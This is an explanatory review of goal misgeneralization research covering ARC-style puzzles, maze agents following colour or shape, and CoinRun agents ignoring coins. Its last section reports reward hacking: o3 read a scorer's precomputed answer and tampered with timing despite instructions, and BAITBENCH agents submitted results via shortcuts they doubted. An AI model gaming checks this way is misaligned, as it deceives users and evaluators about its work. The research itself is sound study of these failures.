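Similar experiments on other models make it more plausible that the effect is general. Goh and colleagues raised the activity of CLIP's emotion neurons while it processed a blank image, which increased the score for the matching emotion word. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in language models that respond to particular image content, and reports that altering them can remove the corresponding things from the models' captions. The studies of concept cells described above did not change neurons' activity in this way, so on this point the evidence from networks is better than the evidence from people.

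### The same puzzles as digits and as colours

Steering a drawing shows that a feature matters, but not whether the model can reason with the concept that feature represents. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning of three models with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the puzzles both as images and as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour in the text version. They had to state their rule as well as produce the grid.

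The team then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers had intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Given the text version, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, using the digits for their colours to break ties, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but it depends on the arbitrary choice of digits for the colours, and it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right using a similarly irrelevant rule about the frequency and size of the digits.

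The models in the table could use the programming language Python. The text figures in the last column are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that Beger and colleagues report.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Correct grids with the intended rule | All answers with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
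| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | not known |

With text, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for more than a quarter of them. Among people's correct answers with a rule clear enough to classify, fewer than a tenth had such a rule. Accuracy therefore made o3 look better at finding the intended ideas than it was. With images, accuracy understated Gemini's ability to find them. Gemini produced the correct grid only 5.8% of the time but found the intended rule four times as often. When it found the rule but got the grid wrong, it had typically misread the size of the grid, the colours or the positions of objects.

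Beger and colleagues conclude that judging models by accuracy can overestimate their competence with text and underestimate it with images. The conclusion about text fits o3 and Gemini better than Claude, which found the intended rule about as often as it got the text puzzles right. Claude also had the right rule for almost 30% of the puzzles it got wrong.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people saw only images. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people working from digits might also find patterns in the digits. People's rules for incorrect grids are also missing, and judging whether a rule is the intended one takes interpretation. When four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 84.8%. A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid, although the two matched in more than 90% of the answers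 the team could compare.

Beger and colleagues also tested whether a model depended on the digits themselves, by replacing them with symbols such as ! and & in puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a harder set in the same format. The accuracy of a later model, GPT-5.2, fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another, although only the arbitrary code for the colours had changed. The researchers suspect that the model had become too used to the digits by training on such puzzles. The experiment doesn't rule out that long rows of symbols are also harder for a language model to process.

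### How often the format changes the result

A model that understands a puzzle should solve it in either format, unless it can't make out the picture. Without Python, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text and 5.6% as images, so its results differed between formats for at least 71.5% of them. Some of those differences could be ordinary variation, since models don't always give the same answer twice. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text puzzles three times, which gives an estimate of how often the result changes when the format stays the same.

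| Model, without Python | Result differs between two text runs | Result differs between text and images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 12% | at least 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 32% | at least 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 18% | at least 61.8% |

Variation between runs is far too small to explain the difference between formats, at least for o3 and Gemini. When o3 could use Python, its accuracy on images rose from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could run image-processing programs to extract the grid as text. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the gap may now be much smaller, but the same comparison can be made with any model that accepts both formats.

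Models can also be inconsistent within one format. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind, each with ten grids to solve, and gave them to models as text. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. On a test with one grid per puzzle, the model could therefore get credit for many rules it couldn't apply reliably.

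Still, 23.2% is much more than luck would produce. If every grid were equally hard and the answers were independent, a model with 63.5% accuracy would solve all ten about 1% of the time. So on some puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B probably found a rule it could apply every time. The number of examples also seems to matter. A small network trained only on these puzzles fully solved 2% of them after three examples of each, and 58.3% after 24.

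Mondorf and colleagues also looked for shared ideas in Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity. They checked whether the vectors for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer together than those for puzzles that required different operations. In one of the middle layers, they were closer 73.4% of the time, against 50% by chance, and 71.6% of the time when only puzzles with similar-looking grids were compared. The result was weaker, at 64.5%, when puzzles were grouped by the ideas they were designed to test, such as "inside and outside".

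The researchers call this evidence correlational because they have not shown that the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles. To test this, they suggest shifting a puzzle's vector from the recolouring group towards the removal group, for example, and checking whether the model then removes the object.

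## Maze agents that follow colour or shape

In a maze, an agent's path usually shows which object it is heading for. Researchers can reward it for reaching one object, then offer it two altered versions, one with the original colour and one with the original shape, and see which it goes to. The example of the dog and the red collar in different corners of the park was an imaginary test of this kind.

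### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues ran the test with an agent that moves a mouse through Procgen Maze, a video game that generates a new maze for every round. The agent earned its only reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was in a different place each time so that the agent couldn't rely on its position. After 200 million steps of training, the agent entered new mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, it took the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where it had to pass through the line to reach it.

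The training reward covered only yellow lines, so neither following colour nor following shape was wrong by that standard. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the agent's behaviour goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted it to collect lines.

A training task is underspecified when several different solutions do equally well on it. Here, "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" earn the same reward in every training maze. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is zero, so by their theorem an agent could follow the wrong feature everywhere. The theorem can't be used to predict which feature an agent will follow, because that must depend on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

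The obvious reading of the 89% is that the agent had learned colour. Later experiments with the maze don't support a claim as general as the one in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, about a similar case. There, a model learns to classify coloured shapes and then has to classify the same shapes with the colours swapped. According to the talk, the model "always learns to generalize based on color" because training finds that solution more easily.

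### A line the agent often couldn't see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original maze when they tried to reproduce the result. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, and software shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, each square is then two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that survived were reduced to one to four coloured pixels. The yellow of the gem also differed slightly from the yellow of the training line.

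The missing lines weaken the result but don't fully account for it. Suppose an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, and is equally likely to reach either one first when it sees both or neither. With those rates of disappearance, it would take the gem 0.5 + (0.5 − 0.2)/2, or 65%, of the time, well short of 89%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, five squares by five, in which both objects were always visible. They redrew the objects in pure colours and removed dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, and they eventually trained more than 1,000 agents. The first agent still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

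### Yellow is red plus green

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trains on. Each agent chose between two objects in the same 1,000 new mazes. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference. They also measured how many steps the agents took, to tell a different preference from a loss of skill. A trained agent needs about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moves at random.

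Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, while several had no preference. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line. With a blue line, some agents took much longer to reach anything. If all the agents had learned "yellow", a green line should have attracted them no more than a red one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek begin their explanation with how the agent receives the picture. It gets three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is full red plus full green.

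| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | bright | bright | dark |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright | dark |
| Red line | bright | dark | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright | dark |
| Blue line | dark | dark | bright |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward doesn't favour any of these. An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to follow colour. A green line looks the same as the yellow training line in that channel, and if the agent goes to the green line, it seems to follow shape.

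Brightness in the green channel can't be the whole explanation. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in that channel, so an agent that responded only to brightness should take each about half the time. An agent that prefers the line must also respond to shape, or at least to how many pixels are bright.

The maze's background textures contain more of some colours than others, which may explain why the red and green lines gave different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference.

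If the choice of channel explains the choice of gem, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a closer fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

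Another result fits even less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization because the line is visible in only one colour channel. But the agents split about evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, which both show up in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek can't explain this. They suspect that some of these agents treat green and blue lines as walls, and may have avoided the yellow line because yellow contains green.

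### One agent in 512

The 100 agents differed only in their random seed. Two agents with the same design, reward and skill in the training maze can still go to different objects when the objects change, which is an example of underspecification.

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An agent that relied mainly on the blue channel would do this, because a yellow line is dark in that channel, but the researchers did not trace the cause. Another unusual agent, trained on a red line, skilfully pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one.

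If one agent in 512 has an unusual preference, a team that trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of producing one. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds, which is good evidence about typical agents but weak evidence about rare ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a finding about one trained model may not hold after retraining with a different seed. They add that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything like a general preference for colour or shape, and that real images rarely contain pure colours.

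### Scoring an agent's preferences

In a May 2026 study, Brown and Young asked whether agents' preferences are regular enough to predict. They trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach objects in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some agents learned one goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. In some cases the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object other than the goal. Every object occupied a 16-by-16-pixel square, so none disappeared.

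For testing, the researchers added a colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond) that no agent had seen in training. This made four colours and six shapes, giving 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. The researchers tested each agent on every pair.

They then gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. The probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is

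P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two objects have equal scores, the agent chooses each half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the agent chooses A with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, with probability 0.88. A gap of 1 is about 174 points on the usual chess rating scale. Reaching neither object has a score of 0, so the agent mostly doesn't pursue an object with a negative score.

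Scores like these can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To check how well the scores fit, Brown and Young calculated them for each agent from three-quarters of its pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. An agent's choices among some altered objects therefore predict its choices among others well, at least when the objects combine the same few colours and shapes.

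Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape, probably because the walls were black too.

### What remains of an earlier goal

Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept preferences from the first. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, valued crosses but still had strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. Across all the agents trained on two goals, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on them.

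When an agent trained on two goals in turn and they shared a feature, it came to value that feature more, and the second goal's new feature gained less value. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on a red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences. Order made little difference when the goals had no features in common.

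The second round of training is a check on the test results. An agent's reward usually dropped when its goal changed, then recovered quickly. Sometimes the reward didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent was already pursuing in unfamiliar objects.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young predict preferences with a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the real network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with an imaginary agent that has ten, and simulates how training would change those ten.

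1. The method describes each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere.
2. The imaginary agent gives the object a value v = φ · Sw. Here w is its ten adjustable numbers, and S is a ten-by-ten table called the saliency matrix, which controls how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the value of others.
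3. The method trains the imaginary agent on the first goal by repeatedly changing w in the direction that most increases J = p + τh(p). The chance of reaching the goal is p = σ(v), and h(p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is 0.5. The number τ sets how much the entropy counts.
4. If the real agent had a second goal, the simulation continues from the w that the first stage produced.
5. The final values give the predicted chances that the agent will reach the first object, the second or neither.

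Without the entropy term, the goal's value would keep rising. With it, the value stops at 1/τ, where the gain from a higher p exactly cancels the loss of entropy. If w₀ is the imaginary agent's w before a stage of training, its w afterwards is approximately

w = w₀ + k·Sᵀφ, where k = (1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Training therefore moves w in a single direction, set by the goal's own features, and only as far as the goal's value requires. (A distractor adds a second direction.)

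Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value of w by adjusting them to reduce the mismatch between the predictions and the real agents' choices. These quantities comprise 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal's value stops rising at 1.43 and the imaginary agent reaches its goal 81% of the time.

The table shows what the equation predicts for single pairs of objects, using the fitted numbers. It does not show measured choices.

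| Training | Choice | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross over red diamond | 82% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond over red cross | 45% |
| Red cross | Blue diamond over nothing | 14% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | Blue diamond over nothing | 76% |

The first two rows both offer a choice between the old shape in a new colour and the old colour in a new shape. The predictions differ because a cross gains value much faster than a diamond. In the last row, the blue diamond keeps most of its value because the second stage contains no blue diamonds, so the agent is never penalized there for going to one.

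The same equation explains why an agent learns less about a new feature when it appears with a familiar one. After training on a red diamond, the imaginary agent already values a red cross for its colour. The cross then needs only about half as much extra value to reach 1.43 as it would without the earlier training, so its shape gains about half as much. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking.

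### How accurate the forecasts are

To measure the mismatch between forecast and behaviour, Brown and Young used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the observed share of each outcome (first object, second object or neither) and q is the predicted share. D is 0 for a perfect forecast. They compared the full method with simpler versions and with two limits that can't forecast anything, because they are fitted to each agent's observed choices.

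| Forecast | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage counts | 0.204 |
| Features don't affect each other | 0.177 |
| Both stages count, but not their order | 0.153 |
| Full method | 0.151 |
| Limit: separate feature values for every agent | 0.125 |
| Limit: separate object scores for every agent | 0.092 |

An agent's earlier training matters, since ignoring it raises the mismatch by about a third. Knowing the order of the stages improves the average forecast very little, though the order can matter a good deal for a particular pair of goals.

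The method also works for training histories that weren't used to fit it. When the researchers held out a quarter of the histories at a time, the mismatch rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. When they fitted the numbers on agents with one goal and predicted agents with two, the mismatch was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a prediction of equal chances.

The full method picked the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs with a clear preference, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded the "neither" outcomes and recalculated the shares. The 79.0% is probably the better comparison with the 89.73% for Elo scores, which also concern only which of two objects wins. If so, we still learn more about an agent's preferences by testing it directly than by knowing its entire training history.

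Brown and Young list several limits of their study. They used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Their method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects made of a colour and a shape but might not suit more complicated goals. They also trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this, which should be true for averages. But the method forecasts from the training history, so it must make the same forecast for two agents that differ only in their seeds. Some of those forecasts would have been wrong for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents.

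### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because neither colour nor shape determined the agents' choice every time. The features differ greatly in strength in Brown and Young's fitted numbers.

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The table leaves out the three features that appeared only in tests. A researcher who trained agents only on red and blue diamonds could have concluded that agents follow colour, while one who used crosses would have concluded that they follow shape. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on one colour and one shape, so their result can't show which feature agents usually follow.

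Visibility probably explains part of the difference. In the original maze, the objects were often only a few pixels, and at that size a line hardly differs from a gem, while colours are still much easier to tell apart. But visibility can't explain all of it, because the agents in the five-by-five maze could see both shapes and most of them still took the yellow gem over the red line.

The two sets of experiments also used different kinds of colour. A yellow gem shares two channels with a yellow line, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use only one. The background also affects which channels objects share. On a black floor, a red cross and a blue cross have no channel in common. On a white floor, both leave a dark cross in the green channel, so an agent that used that channel would detect the same shape in both cases. Nobody has reported testing the same network with the same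 objects on different floors, which would show how much of the preference for shape comes from the picture format.

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their convolutional network, which scans small filters across a picture. Earlier work found that such networks favour shape over colour when they classify objects, though the classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues tested favoured texture over shape. But Langosco and colleagues, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek, also used convolutional networks in their agents, though of a different design, so this type of network doesn't favour shape under all conditions.

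### What the choice reveals about the goal

All three studies show which feature guides an agent's choice, but not what the agent can recognize. An agent that goes to the yellow gem may be unable to tell a gem from a line, or it may tell them apart and go to yellow things anyway. To find out, researchers could train a simple program to identify the object's shape from the activity in the agent's network, as Singer and colleagues did with drawings of man-made and natural objects. If the program succeeds, the network has information about shape that isn't guiding the choice.

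Designers also have to choose altered objects on which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent might either follow yellow or use the green channel and prefer lines. On a black background, either kind of agent would take a yellow gem over a red line about 80% of the time, allowing for accidents, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a thousand trials would not distinguish them. If the line is green instead, an agent that follows yellow should take the gem about 80% of the time, and the other kind about 20%. Each choice of the gem then favours "yellow" by 4 to 1, and ten mazes would usually settle the question for that agent. An agent trained with another seed would need its own test.

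## Agents that ignore the coin they were trained to collect

The maze agents had to choose between two objects, but in the video game CoinRun only the coin earns a reward. An agent trained to collect it can still run straight past it. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past lava, circular saws and moving enemies. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level. In the levels Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

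An agent was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, then tested with the coin moved to random places that the agent could reach. It still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout, but in every training level the path to the coin had also been the path to the end.

### A coin the agent can't see

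An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues calculated how many coins an agent would collect if it couldn't see them. Their agent collected visible coins more often than that, so the coin seems to have influenced its path somewhat.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no such influence. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The two teams used different training algorithms, and Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory and trained on about a thousand times as many levels. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

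The invisible coin is a good control because the agent's skill stays the same. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a cruder baseline, a policy that moves right and jumps at random. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, compared with 59.13% for a standard trained agent. The standard agent played 50,000 levels, so chance would shift its score by only a few tenths of a percentage point. But a trained agent also survives longer, so it runs into more coins, and Armstrong and colleagues think this may explain the whole gap. They also saw the standard agent jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

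### One network, two proxies

The network in these agents has two outputs. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

They first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

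The researchers then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. If the actor had been aiming for that spot, the agent should have stopped there or come back. Instead, it kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got that far. The actor's proxy was therefore "move right", while the critic's was closer to "reach the wall".

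Engineers who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The critic's estimates are part of the same network and look like a direct record of what the agent values, but the agent doesn't use them to choose its moves.

### Does the agent detect the coin?

An agent might run past a coin because its network doesn't distinguish the coin from its surroundings, or because the network does but this has no effect on the agent's moves. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent that had trained for about 2 billion steps with the coin at the end of every level. They searched one layer of its network for patterns of activity that tended to occur together, and found separate ones for coins, saws, enemies and long walls. They also measured how much each pattern contributed to the critic's estimate of how likely the agent was to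 complete the level, and found that coins usually raised it.

One mistake supports the idea that the network was detecting coins. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin, which also suggests that the detector was crude. They suspect that the network identifies objects by small arrangements of pixels, which is enough in a game with only a handful of pictures.

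The measured contributions don't reliably show what the agent is pursuing, because coins and long walls always appeared together. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, with much the same result. It could also add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. The comparison of images with and without coins suggests that Langosco and colleagues' critic had learned something close to this. Their maps of which pixels affected the critic's estimate highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin.

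Editing the network gives stronger evidence, for the same reason that steering did with drawings of smiles. Hilton and colleagues removed the pattern for saws from the input to the next layer. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of a saw, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed, so the network had been using that pattern to avoid saws. It must also have had other ways to detect them, because the original agent failed 32.20% of levels when the saws were invisible.

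Hilton and colleagues made such edits for saws and for enemies moving left, but not for coins. If someone removed the coin pattern from an agent trained with the coin always at the end, and the agent still completed as many levels, the network would be detecting the coin but its moves wouldn't depend on that detection.

A coin detector that works in training might still fail when the coin is placed somewhere new. Hilton and colleagues suspect that networks develop recognizable features only for things that vary enough in training. Their levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the end, so training never required the detector to work anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues' agent may therefore have failed to recognize the moved coin, or it may have recognized the coin and kept running.

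### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. According to Armstrong and colleagues' figure, an agent that always runs to the end misses about 41% of randomly placed coins, so it would lose only about 0.8% of the available reward when 2% of levels have one. That small loss was still enough to change what most agents learned to do.

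Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins scattered over only the last 20% of each level, and it then collected coins anywhere. This shows that a network of that kind can learn to find coins by sight after quite mild variation in their position, but not that an agent trained without the variation could already do so. To meet Shah and colleagues' condition for goal misgeneralization, engineers would have to take the original agent and check that a little further training was enough to make it collect coins anywhere.

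A small amount of variation in training isn't always enough to stop an agent from learning a proxy. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, and varied the size of the region around the top right corner where the cheese could appear. The agent still used the corner as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

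Designers often won't know which variation matters, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that search for it automatically. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in the new conditions. Goal misgeneralization is most likely to matter when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0.

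Standard training maximizes the average reward, and rare levels barely affect an average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the worst regret instead. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose a coin is worth 1 and a perfect agent always gets it. An agent that runs past a moved coin then has a regret of 1 in that level, however rare such levels are. An adversary is a second program that selects levels to maximize the agent's regret, so it will keep selecting levels like that one until the agent stops ignoring the coin.

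This method provably works if it minimizes the worst-case regret. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training reduces the worst-case regret to at most ε, the agent's average regret is also at most ε under any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. Maximizing the average reward doesn't guarantee this.

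The experiments used simple grid mazes, not CoinRun. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and keys are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test. The agents received the maze as a grid of yes-or-no values rather than a picture, so trouble seeing the cheese probably doesn't explain why they ignored it.

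With standard training, agents pursued the proxy unless about 10% of the levels in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze, were distinguishing levels. When 1% of the corner maze levels were distinguishing, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods went to the cheese. The most advanced method, which could alter levels and calculated the exact regret, kept agents from pursuing the proxy in all three mazes at every share tested above 0, down to 1 level in 100,000.

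Regret can rarely be calculated exactly, because that requires knowing the best possible score in every level. When the advanced method had to estimate that score from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than standard training in the key maze. A level with few chests may allow a high score that the agent never reaches, so the estimate is too low and the agent's poor play looks acceptable.

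The method also assumes that designers can generate distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in those levels. If the training levels include none, the adversary can succeed only if it can create one by altering a level. In CoinRun, it would have to be able to move the coin.

### Two hypotheses and one bit

Armstrong and colleagues considered the case where designers can't reward the agent in the new levels at all. Their agent used ACE, an algorithm that searches for different reward functions that fit the same training data. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward, and stored images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with the training images and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

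The agent could then pursue the average of the two hypotheses, or it could show a person one typical image for each and ask them to choose. The person's choice supplies one bit of information. The researchers then trained the agent for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as the reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
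| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The agent with feedback also turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. It still missed more than a quarter of them, and the comparison favours it because only it had practised in levels with moved coins. ACE is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it finds the two hypotheses, so other researchers can't check or repeat that step.

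If the result is right, it bears on whether a network can represent the coin separately from the end of the level. The training levels never separated the two, but ACE produced a hypothesis about the coin when given unlabelled images that did. The information needed for the intended goal was available, and one bit from a person was enough to select that goal. A problem with a hundred plausible proxies would require more questions, and the person can't choose a hypothesis that the algorithm didn't find.

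### An accurate model of the world and an open goal

Playing well in varied conditions doesn't guarantee that an agent has the right goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show formally why in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it pursues its goal in the best possible way after any change in its environment. They cite an earlier proof that such an agent must have learned how its environment works, including what causes what. But that proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't show that the goal is the right one.

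Friedl and colleagues then consider two goals for which the best behaviour is the same in all the training conditions but very different elsewhere. If a training method might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, it might produce one that pursues the wrong goal once conditions change. In CoinRun, for example, an agent could have a perfect model of the game, including the fact that touching the coin ends the level, and still run to the wall.

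The result doesn't account for inductive bias, so it shows only that such an outcome is possible. It still rules out the argument that an agent which understands its environment well enough must also understand what its designers wanted it to do there.

Their own example is a program that judges whether computer code is correct. Suppose an engineer labels the training examples without making a mistake. The program may learn to output whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These answers differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

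### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. In wrong specification, by contrast, designers write a reward that differs from what they want. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent trained on a wrongly specified reward scores well on it while failing to do what its designers want, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized also scores badly on the reward, as the CoinRun agent does when it misses the coin.

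Unlike the CoinRun agent, which received only pixels and rewards, a language-model agent can answer questions about what its designers wanted. Shah and colleagues imagined an assistant that had always booked restaurants for a user named Alice before the Covid pandemic and kept booking them during it, even though it knew she now preferred video calls.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes agents that could say what the user wanted but acted against it. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. Instead, it wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

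An answer given afterwards is weak evidence about what influenced the model while it was working. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating did fit the user's intention. But METR also told the model in advance to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and this made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

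Later evidence is more mixed about how much agents understand. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs where they had cheated. In 404 of these (59.3%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 291 of the 404, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, so it may not have understood that the user would object. In the other 113, about one in six of the 681 runs, it expressed doubt about its method and submitted the result anyway. These counts depend on how another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged what the agents wrote, and an agent can recognize a problem without writing about it.

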